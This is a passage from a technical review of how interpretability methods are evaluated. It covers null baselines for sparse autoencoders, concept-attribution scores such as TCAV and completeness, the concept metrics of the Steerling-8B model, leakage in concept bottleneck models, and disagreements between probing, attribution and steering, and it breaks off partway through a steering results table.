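Korznikov and colleagues ran their main tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents. The best handicapped SAE scored 0.87 on descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing, measured with RAVEL's disentanglement score. They conclude that the current scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful latents.

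These comparisons use whichever handicapped version did best on each score, so no single random dictionary matched full training on everything. The averages over three training runs of one SAE design, BatchTopK, show more variation:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
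| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three layers of two models, full training gave significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better sparse probing in only 21 and better causal editing in only 20. Even the frozen decoder in the table contains some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions to vary in the same way as the model's real vectors. When they drew the directions evenly from the whole space instead, its sparse probing score was 0.67.

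#### Which part a score depends on

Freezing part of an SAE is a fair test only of scores that depend on that part. Description and probing scores don't depend on the decoder, as Chanin's shuffled SAE showed, so it is not surprising that SAEs with frozen decoders do well on them. These results show that an SAE can learn useful activations without learning good decoder directions.

The frozen encoder is the stricter test for these scores, and the fully trained SAE clearly beats it on descriptions. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while at least two thirds of the fully trained SAE's latents must have scored 0.7 or more for the average to reach 0.90. Sparse probing separates the two less well. Guessing scores 0.5, so the frozen encoder's 0.64 is more than 60% of the way from guessing to the fully trained SAE's score. With 73,728 random latents to choose from,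 a researcher can usually find one that happens to correlate with a concept.

Causal editing depends on the directions, so the frozen decoder is the relevant comparison. An edit that changes nothing would score 0 for changing the targeted fact and 1 for leaving other facts alone, or 0.5 overall. The frozen decoder improved on 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the fully trained SAE did.

The same starting point matters for the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, where all the causal editing scores were between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen dictionary for Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0 and a probing score at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The handicapped dictionaries came close to the fully trained SAEs on these layers mainly because full training raised the score so little.

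#### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The soft-frozen decoder, the version that matched full training on causal editing, is still partly trained, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions can hardly move. They calculate a chance below 10⁻³⁰⁰ that any latent could reach a given concept's direction. They also observed that after 5% of an ordinary SAE's training, most of its directions were still close to their random starting points, yet its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

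The calculation is about reaching the concept's direction almost exactly, but a latent can learn a lot without doing so. Suppose r is a latent's starting direction and c is the direction of a concept. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. The latent may turn to

d = 0.8r + 0.6c

This latent still has a cosine of 0.8 with r, as the rule requires, but its cosine with the concept is now 0.6. That is about thirty times the typical value for a random direction, so a dictionary of such latents has learned much about the model's concepts.

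Tightening the rule weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. When each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting point, explained variance fell to 0.69, but causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, even though a latent could then have a cosine of at most about 0.31 with the concept. Causal editing therefore doesn't require accurate directions, which makes the score weak evidence that a latent's direction is the model's direction for a concept. But the fully frozen decoder did much worse, so the result doesn't show that random directions do as well as learned ones.

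### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial vectors with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each vector was the sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the data.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had latents that matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, *TopK*, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps the same number of latents active on every vector, while BatchTopK fixes this number only on average over many vectors. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for solutions that reconstruct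 the vectors without using the true features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. Explained variance was about 71% for all four designs. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages understate how well the SAEs do, because they count rare and common features equally. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovers the common features therefore recovers much of what is in a typical vector. Still, an explained variance of 71% doesn't show whether an SAE has recovered 8% or 43% of the features, and a researcher may be looking for a rare feature.

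The success of TopK doesn't settle which design to use. On Gemma-2-2B, the gap between handicapped and fully trained SAEs was about the same for TopK as for the other designs. TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, and Matryoshka SAEs did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on that data, so the ranking must depend on how the SAEs are trained or how recovery is measured.

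### Untrained dictionaries and labelled images

Scores that use labelled concepts also need null baselines. In June 2026, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. All their data are images, so the results may not carry over to text. The main comparison used vectors from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. One dataset contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour, and the other contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

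Two of the scores that Klotz and colleagues tested are meant to measure monosemanticity. One averages the similarity of the images that activate a latent, giving more weight to stronger activations. It barely distinguished the trained SAEs from the untrained one or from random activations on either dataset. The other, the feature monosemanticity score (FMS), also barely distinguished them on the bird images, but it did separate all three conditions on the everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues averaged both scores over all latents, although neither was designed to rate a whole dictionary. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using such averages to compare SAEs than against using the scores to examine single latents.

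A third score measures whether images that are neighbours in the original space are still neighbours in the SAE's activations. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones, probably because random projections roughly preserve distances, so an SAE can keep neighbours together without learning any concepts.

Two scores that Klotz and colleagues designed themselves passed the test. The *matching score* finds the latent, or the combination of up to three latents, that best predicts each label, and averages the F1 scores. It was clearly lower for the untrained SAE and for random activations. But the untrained SAE's score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size before comparing dictionaries. The same correction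 would make sense for sparse probing, which also bases its score on the best of many thousands of latents.

The other score uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image generator might change a bird's breast from plain to spotted and leave the rest of the picture alone. The latents matched to "spotted" should then switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

score = average change in the added concept's latents − average change in the removed concept's latents

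where switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 40% of pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. For the untrained SAE and for random activations, it was close to zero on both datasets. This was the clearest separation of any score in the study. A latent that matches a label by accident has no reason to respond when only the labelled attribute changes.

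The matching score and the paired-image score sometimes ranked trained SAEs differently. As TopK dictionaries for the bird images grew, their matching scores mostly improved, but their paired-image scores peaked early and then fell sharply. A useful score must at least be higher for trained dictionaries than for untrained ones, but two scores that meet this requirement can still give different rankings of trained SAEs.

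## How much of the output is credited to the model's concepts?

Many of the scores described so far are computed without the model's output, so a dictionary can beat a null baseline even if its latents contribute little to what the model writes. Attribution-based measures divide credit for an output, such as the logit of the next token, among concepts. The result depends on how credit is defined. A concept might get credit because increasing it slightly would change the output, because it is enough to predict the output, or because it is part of the sum from which the model computes the output.

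### Sensitivity to a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured sensitivity in image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their vectors at some layer. The direction v at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*. The sensitivity of the zebra logit ℓ to stripes, for a picture with vector h, is the directional derivative

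S = ∇ℓ(h) · v

where ∇ℓ(h) lists how fast the logit changes with each number in h. If S is 2, moving h by 0.01 along v raises the logit by about 0.02. The *TCAV score* (for "testing with concept activation vectors") summarises a whole class:

TCAV = number of zebra pictures with S > 0 / number of zebra pictures

The score uses only the sign of S. If more stripes would raise the logit very slightly in 95 of 100 pictures and lower it sharply in the other five, the score is 0.95.

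Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removes meaningless directions, but an unimportant concept can still pass. For example, if the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 500 runs is about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5.

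Like a probe, the vector can also pick up things that often accompany the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the three most similar showed pinstripes.

Sensitivity to a concept doesn't depend on whether the concept is present. For example, if a language model's last-layer vector h goes straight into the unembedding, the logit of token y is h · W_y, where W_y is the token's row of the unembedding. The gradient of this logit with respect to h is W_y for every text. The logit of "October" is therefore as sensitive to a month direction in a text about chess as in a diary, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Measuring how much the month concept contributed to a particular output also requires knowing how strongly the concept was active.

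### Are the concepts enough?

A model can be sensitive to every concept on a researcher's list and still rely mostly on others. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced the *completeness score* to detect this. The method reduces each input x to a list of concept scores c(x). A small network g turns the list back into a vector, and the rest of the original model, h, turns that vector into an answer. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives the main term of the score as

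max over g of P[y = the class with the highest h(g(c(x)))]

which is the best accuracy one can reach from the concept scores alone. The full score rescales it so that guessing gets 0 and the original model's accuracy gets 1.

If there is one yes-or-no concept and the model answers yes or no, the main term is how often one could correctly guess the model's answer from the concept. Suppose half of all inputs contain the concept, and the model says yes to 90% of these and to 30% of the others. The best guess is "yes" when the concept is present and "no" when it is absent, which is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of the time.

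*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends computing completeness after TCAV and labelling more concepts if the score is too low. But a low score doesn't show how much is missing. Suppose a model outputs yes when an odd number of independent concepts are present, each of which occurs half the time. Leaving one of them off the list reduces accuracy to chance. A high score can also mislead, for the same reason that a powerful probe's accuracy can. In the original experiments, g had two layers and 500 hidden units, so it could combine the concept scores in ways that the model does not.

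*Sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness* avoid training a new network. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models, uses them to evaluate rationales, which are the snippets of a text that support an answer. If p is the probability that the model gives to its answer, then

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because it preserves the answer on its own, and high comprehensiveness, because the answer suffers without it.

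The same test works for concepts. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, rank an SAE's latents by their contribution to the logit of the correct class, and then either keep only the top k or remove them:

Suff@k = average of (ℓ_full − ℓ_keep) / |ℓ_full|

Comp@k = average of (ℓ_full − ℓ_remove) / |ℓ_full|

If the logit is 10 with all latents, 8 with only the top ten and 3 with the top ten removed, sufficiency is 0.2 and comprehensiveness is 0.7. Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the discarded latents had lowered the logit, the top ten alone might give a logit of 12 and a sufficiency of −0.2.

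Zhu and Luo tested a dictionary that three image models share. When they kept only the top ten shared latents (a test of sufficiency), the predicted class was the same as with the full dictionary for 62% to 88% of images, depending on the model. When they removed those ten (a test of comprehensiveness), it was the same for 26% to 48%. A dictionary of random directions did worse on both tests.

However, ℓ_full is the logit that the complete dictionary produces from its reconstruction of the models' vectors, so the scores don't penalize the dictionary for what it leaves out. The dictionary explains only about 60% of the variance in those vectors. The logits also come from a linear classifier that Zhu and Luo trained on the vectors, so the scores divide credit for a probe's output.

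### Building the concepts into a language model

Crediting concepts is simpler if the model has to compute its answer from them, as in the concept bottleneck models Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. If the answer is a weighted sum of the predicted concept values, each concept contributes its value times its weight.

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a language model, Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which means it generates text by filling in masked tokens, and it does this in blocks of 64.

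Its concepts come from the training text. A language model tagged 44 million passages, the researchers grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts, and a smaller model then marked which concepts occur in each of 11 billion passages. Steerling-8B learns a direction Kᵢ for each of these *known* concepts and gives it an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 at every token. It also has three times as many *unknown* concepts, with directions Uⱼ and activations uⱼ. These have no labels, and training uses them to represent what the known concepts leave out. The model's final vector is then

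h = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …, û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …, and the *residual* ε is whatever remains. Multiplying by the unembedding splits the logit of token y in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Each concept's contribution to a token's logit is its activation multiplied by K · W_y. If a month concept has an activation of 0.8 and K · W_y is 2.5 for "October", the concept adds 2.0 to that token's logit. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active on a token.

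This split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, because ε is defined as whatever k̂ and û don't account for. The three terms would still add up to the logit if k̂ and û were random vectors and ε were adjusted to match. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact split would be uninformative if the residual made up most of the logit. They therefore train the unknown concepts to match what the known ones leave out, and randomly delete some of the residual during training so that the model doesn't learn to depend on it.

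### Steerling-8B's metrics

Madsen and colleagues track four metrics. The table shows each one after pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, after a further 150 billion tokens of "mid-training" with more mathematics and code, and after training to follow instructions.

| Metric | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
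| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

*Concept loss* measures whether the known concepts are active in the right passages. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so the model's probability for the whole passage is

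q = 1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2) …

The loss is −ln q if the label is present and −ln(1 − q) if it is absent, where q is the predicted probability that it is present, averaged over all known concepts and passages. Nearly every concept is absent from any given passage, so a program can have a low loss without using the text. Suppose 10 of 33,000 equally common concepts occur in each passage. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10/33,000 would have a loss of 0.0028. A loss of 0.002 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the loss of such a program on the real labels.

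*Independence loss* measures whether the known and unknown parts overlap. With k̂ and û for n tokens as the rows of two tables, K and U, and each column's average subtracted, it is

‖UᵀK‖² / (d²(n − 1))

where d is the number of dimensions and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. It is zero if no dimension of k̂ is correlated with any dimension of û. But it has no fixed maximum, and it depends on the length of the vectors as well as their overlap. Doubling the length of both k̂ and û would multiply it by 16 without changing any correlation. Madsen and colleagues interpret the value of 2.863 after instruction training as greater overlap, but part of the rise could also come from longer vectors. The measure also misses any relation between the two parts that isn't linear.

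*Known concept alignment* uses the logit lens to find the tokens that a concept's direction Kᵢ promotes most. A language model then rates how well these tokens match the concept's label and description, from 1 (no relation) to 5 (the tokens unambiguously represent the concept).

To support this metric, Madsen and colleagues asked people to rate names for groups of words typical of a concept. The names in Guide Labs' library averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for deliberately chosen near misses. These ratings show that the library's names suit the concepts' typical words, but they don't test whether the judge and people agree about the tokens that the model's own directions favour.

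Alignment also says nothing about when a concept is active. A direction could favour month names and be active on texts about bishops.

Mid-training included four short phases that taught the model to favour a concept's typical words when the concept's direction is added to the vectors. The model was therefore partly trained for alignment, which Madsen and colleagues present as the one metric that training doesn't target. Their description is true of pretraining, and alignment rose by only 0.04 after mid-training.

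### What counts as a contribution

*Concept contribution* is the metric that credits the output to concepts. For each predicted token y it is

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

and the reported figure is the average over many predictions. Suppose the known concepts add 3 to the logit of "October", the unknown concepts subtract 2.5 and the residual adds 0.5. The contribution is 5.5/6, or 0.92. But the logit is only 1, and the two concept terms together supply 0.5 of it, so half of the net logit comes from the residual. The known concepts, the only ones with labels from the library, make up half of the total magnitude. A reader who takes 0.92 to mean that named concepts explain 92% of the prediction would be wrong on both counts.

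The choice between tokens can be even less dependent on concepts, because it depends on differences between logits:

| Token | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "October" | +3 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| "September" | +3 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.79 |

"October" is 7.4 times as likely as "September", and the whole difference comes from the residual. The concept terms are large but identical for both tokens, so they cancel in the softmax. Concept terms for real tokens won't match exactly, but any amount the concepts add equally to every logit raises the score without affecting what the model writes. Breaking down the difference between the top two logits instead would avoid this, and listing the known and unknown terms separately would show how much of the credit goes to labelled concepts.

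A designer can also raise the score without making any concept clearer. If the model has no residual, the contribution is always 1.0, however poorly the concepts match their labels. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual but kept it because the model was considerably less capable without it. In mid-training they raised the rate at which they deleted parts of the residual from 10% to 30%, which probably explains some of the rise from 0.851 to 0.876.

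### Do the metrics improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also trained many smaller models with the concept module, some of Steerling's kind and some that write from left to right, over a thousandfold range of compute. All four metrics improved with compute in both families. To describe the trend, they fitted

m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

where C is the compute, e is the value that the metric approaches, and A and β set how fast it gets there. A second formula replaces the compute term with separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They fitted both formulas to the small models and used them to predict Steerling-8B's scores after mid-training. R² is the share of the variation among the small models that the formula explains.

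| Metric | Steerling-8B | Predicted from compute (R²) | Predicted from parameters and tokens (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 (0.65) | 0.002 (0.89) |
| Independence loss | 1.55 | 2.16 (0.75) | 0.62 (0.94) |
| Concept contribution | 0.876 | 0.915 (0.50) | 0.844 (0.88) |
| Known concept alignment | 3.77 | 3.87 (0.64) | 3.97 (0.93) |

Compute alone explains only half to three quarters of the variation. The second formula explains much more because models with the same compute differ systematically. Larger models trained on fewer tokens have lower concept and independence losses, while smaller models trained on more tokens have better alignment, so no single way of dividing compute between model size and training tokens is best for all four metrics.

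Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B's independence loss as better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction based on compute. The other formula, which fits the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. The actual loss was two and a half times as high, so by that formula the model did worse than expected. The predictions for contribution and alignment were closer, but they were based on small models that, unlike Steerling-8B, had not been through mid-training.

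The metrics also did not improve steadily while Steerling-8B was training. Contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 over the pretraining run, but concept loss fell early and then crept back up, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third, and independence loss rose sharply in the last third to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the late rise to a schedule that masked too much of the text just as the model had to rely more on its own concept predictions. The problem had not appeared in the small test runs. The evidence that interpretability improves with scale therefore comes mainly from comparing models of different sizes, and a change in the training recipe can outweigh that trend.

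### Leakage

Even if known concepts supplied the entire logit, their labels might not fully describe the information the model used. The exact value of a concept's activation can carry extra information, as it did for the impure units in the experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. In a concept bottleneck, this is called *leakage*. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution would correctly predict how the logit changes with the activation, but a reader would credit sports with an effect partly due to gender.

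Concepts can leak even when the model predicts them accurately. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on a distinction between *sufficient* representations, which keep all the information about a concept, and *minimal* ones, which contain no other information. Training a model to predict concept labels rewards sufficiency but not minimality.

To detect leakage, researchers compare the predicted concept values with the true labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task when

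I(ĉ; Y) > I(c; Y)

where ĉ is the predicted value, c the label, Y the answer and I the mutual information. Suppose a model has to tell contracts from recipes, both are equally common, and every text mentions a month. The label "mentions a month" is always 1 and reveals nothing about the answer. If the predicted value is 0.97 for contracts and 0.91 for recipes, it reveals the answer completely, so the concept leaks 1 bit.

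*Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages this difference over concepts for four designs of concept bottleneck. The standard design scored 0.052, and two designs that represent concepts in richer ways scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model also uses its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between 0.098 and 0.108 may not be reliable.

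Mutual information is hard to estimate, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its estimates depended on the classifier used. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler comparison. It trains one linear classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted values, and repeats this with increasingly long lists of concepts. If the predicted values give a higher F1 score, they must contain information about the answer that the labels don't.

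*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies two more tests to image models. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer relate to the images or the answers, and retrains the model. If the model is still accurate, its concept layer must be passing on other information. The second replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values. This should help a model that relies on the concepts, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model was using something else. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model that learns its concepts without labels leaked strongly because its final layer could infer the class from the exact activations.

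To limit leakage in Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted activations with the true labels during training. They did this all the time at the start of pretraining and half the time by the end, then phased it out during mid-training because there are no labels when the model is in use. None of the four metrics measures leakage directly, because none compares the information about the next token in the activations with that in the labels.

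### Models with side channels

A list of concepts rarely contains everything that a task requires, so many newer models add a *side channel*, which passes other information about the input to the final step. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) separates two properties that people confuse in such models. A prediction has *functional* interpretability if a person can follow the final step, for example because it is a weighted sum. It has *representation* interpretability if everything that goes into that step has a meaning people understand. For example, the final step could be a weighted sum that gives every concept a weight of zero and relies on a single side-channel neuron that already contains the answer. A person could follow that sum, but it wouldn't explain how the model reached the answer.

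To measure how much a model relies on its concepts, Debot and Marra run it twice, once normally and once with the side channel set to a value that doesn't depend on the input. The *sidechannel independence score* (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree. If they agree on 600 of 1,000 test inputs, the SIS is 60%. The inequality Debot and Marra use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 64%, which is wider than the 58% to 62% they report.

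Completeness doesn't measure how much of the output is credited to the model's concepts. Debot and Marra discuss a later version of the completeness score, which divides the information that the concepts carry about the answer by the information that the concepts and the input carry together. If the concepts determine the answer, the score is 1 even for the model that doesn't use them because its concept weights are all zero.

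They tested five designs on photographs of celebrities, and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS scores, even on the digit task, where the concepts are the two digits and the side channel is unnecessary. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs raised the scores, often with little loss of accuracy. One model that used a weighted sum to judge whether people looked young was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% with it, and its largest weights moved from unlabelled neurons to concepts such as grey hair.

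The trade-off was much worse when the last step was too simple for the task. A weighted sum of digit labels can't pick out the correct total, so models with a linear last step could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. Making the last step easier to follow can therefore make a model rely more on information that nobody can interpret.

Part of the gap in SIS may come from how Debot and Marra switched the side channel off. Models trained with the penalty learned a replacement value, but for most of the others, Debot and Marra used the average of the side channel's vectors. The last step of those models was never trained on this average and may have worked poorly with it. Agreement can also be high because one class is very common. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, a model that always chose that class without its side channel would agree with an accurate model about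 90% of the time.

Debot and Marra treat only labelled concepts as interpretable, so by their standard Steerling-8B's side channel includes its unknown concepts as well as its residual. Concept contribution gives the unknown concepts full credit. One could compute an SIS for the model by fixing the unknown concepts and the residual at values that don't depend on the text, then counting how often the most likely token stays the same. In the example with "October" and "September", the known concepts add 3 to both logits, so without the other two terms both months would have the same probability.

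## Do interpretability scores, attribution scores and interventions agree?

Description scores and probes test what can be learned from a unit's activity, attribution scores divide credit for an output among inputs or units, and interventions change the model and observe the effect. Several studies have applied more than one of these methods to the same property or units, and the results often disagree.

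### Deleting what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes can read from its vectors. They removed one property at a time from the last layer and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. Their removal method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
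2. Delete the directions that the probe uses. If the probe has a single direction w, each vector h becomes h − [(w · h)/(w · w)]w, and its reading for w is then zero.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and delete its directions too. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

Deleting many directions from a vector damages it regardless of what those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the correct word 94% of the time because that word was in the input.

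| Property | Guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
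| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could easily find the boundaries of phrases, but deleting this information did not hurt performance. For names, the probe beat guessing by only 7 points, yet deleting the information lowered performance by 11 points. The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because deleting 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors did nearly as much damage.

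Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the model. The correlation they report is close to zero, but it uses raw accuracy, which is high for names mainly because most words aren't names. When the accuracy of guessing is subtracted from probe accuracy, the same figures give a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the damage from deleting the property. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The individual cases are better evidence that a probe can read a property the model doesn't use.

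The deletion may also remove more than the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered fully, but this doesn't prove that nothing else was lost, because the labels also help by themselves. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, its accuracy was 57% originally and 66% with the tags deleted and the labels supplied. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) report in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that INLP also makes random changes to the vectors, and that mean projection and LEACE are more targeted.

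The layers where probes are accurate also differ from the layers where deletion does the most harm. When the word was visible, probes predicted its part of speech with more than 80% accuracy from every layer, but deleting this information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, probes were accurate only towards the end of the network, but deletion did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12.

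Deleting information tests whether the model needs it to produce a behaviour. Activation patching, which replaces a vector with one from another input, tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

### Latents that a probe shares with the model

SAEs can be used to test which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* studies a probe that separates true from false statements in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. It ranks SAE latents by how closely they align with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.10, and their top latents overlapped by about 12%.

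Removing latents that ranked high in both probe alignment and sensitivity changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of latents that only aligned with the probe changed it in 6%, and removing random ones in 1%. The probe's direction therefore contained some of what the model used, but also much that it didn't use. These figures don't show whether the probe adds anything to the sensitivity ranking. Testing that would require also removing latents chosen by sensitivity alone.

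The gap also differs between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a word to its broader category, then tested whether they control the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored relatively high on both tests, but Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy on the first and low scores on the second. Researchers who find that a probe's direction affects predictions in one model therefore need to test it again in other models.

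### What activates a latent and what it does

Arad and colleagues scored 100 SAE latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that input and output scores were high in different layers. In the first half of the network, latents typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. The words that activated them resembled their top logit-lens tokens, but amplifying the latents didn't make the model write those tokens. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Latents in the layers between scored low on both.

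This separation comes partly from how the scores are defined. Both use the same list of 20 logit-lens tokens, and a language model seldom repeats the word it has just read. A latent that is active on "contact" and makes "lenses" more likely can therefore score high on both only if the list contains both words. Arad and colleagues found a few such latents. One had "contact" at the top of its list and "lenses" further down, and amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Similar latents linked "long" to "term" and "mission" to "statement". Without the second word in the list, the output score would have been low even if the latent had the same effect.

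A middle-layer latent with a low score may still affect the model's output through the later layers, all of which the logit lens skips.

To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues amplified a latent while the model continued 50 short prompts by up to 20 tokens. Continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. The average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9, but did not change significantly when they kept the same number of random latents. The output score and the test count the same tokens, so this mainly shows that a latent's effect on the next token persists over a longer text.

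Later work that doesn't rely on the logit lens has found the same gap between activation and steering. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents do interpretability research with SAEs. Several agents found latents that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these latents steered reliably. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents with the best activation statistics were not the best for steering. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about equally well.

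That last result can be consistent with the weak overlap in *Decodability is Not Causality* because the two studies made different interventions. Removing a latent tests whether the model was relying on it, while adding its direction tests whether later layers respond to it. Later layers may respond to a direction that the model rarely uses.

### Steerling-8B under steering

Steerling-8B is a good test of whether attribution and steering agree, because both use the same concept directions. During pretraining, the share of logit magnitude that comes from known and unknown concepts (concept contribution) rose from 0.62 to 0.85. Madsen and colleagues then tested whether a late version of the model could be steered.

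They scaled a concept's direction to length 1, giving e, and added γe to the model's vectors at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. The strength was

γ = τ / (largest value of e · W_y over all tokens y)

where τ is the same for every concept. Some directions shift the logits more than others, and this formula gives them all the same largest direct effect. For each of 72 random concepts, the model continued a fixed prompt by 128 tokens. A language model rated how strongly the concept was present and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

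| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, nothing added | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
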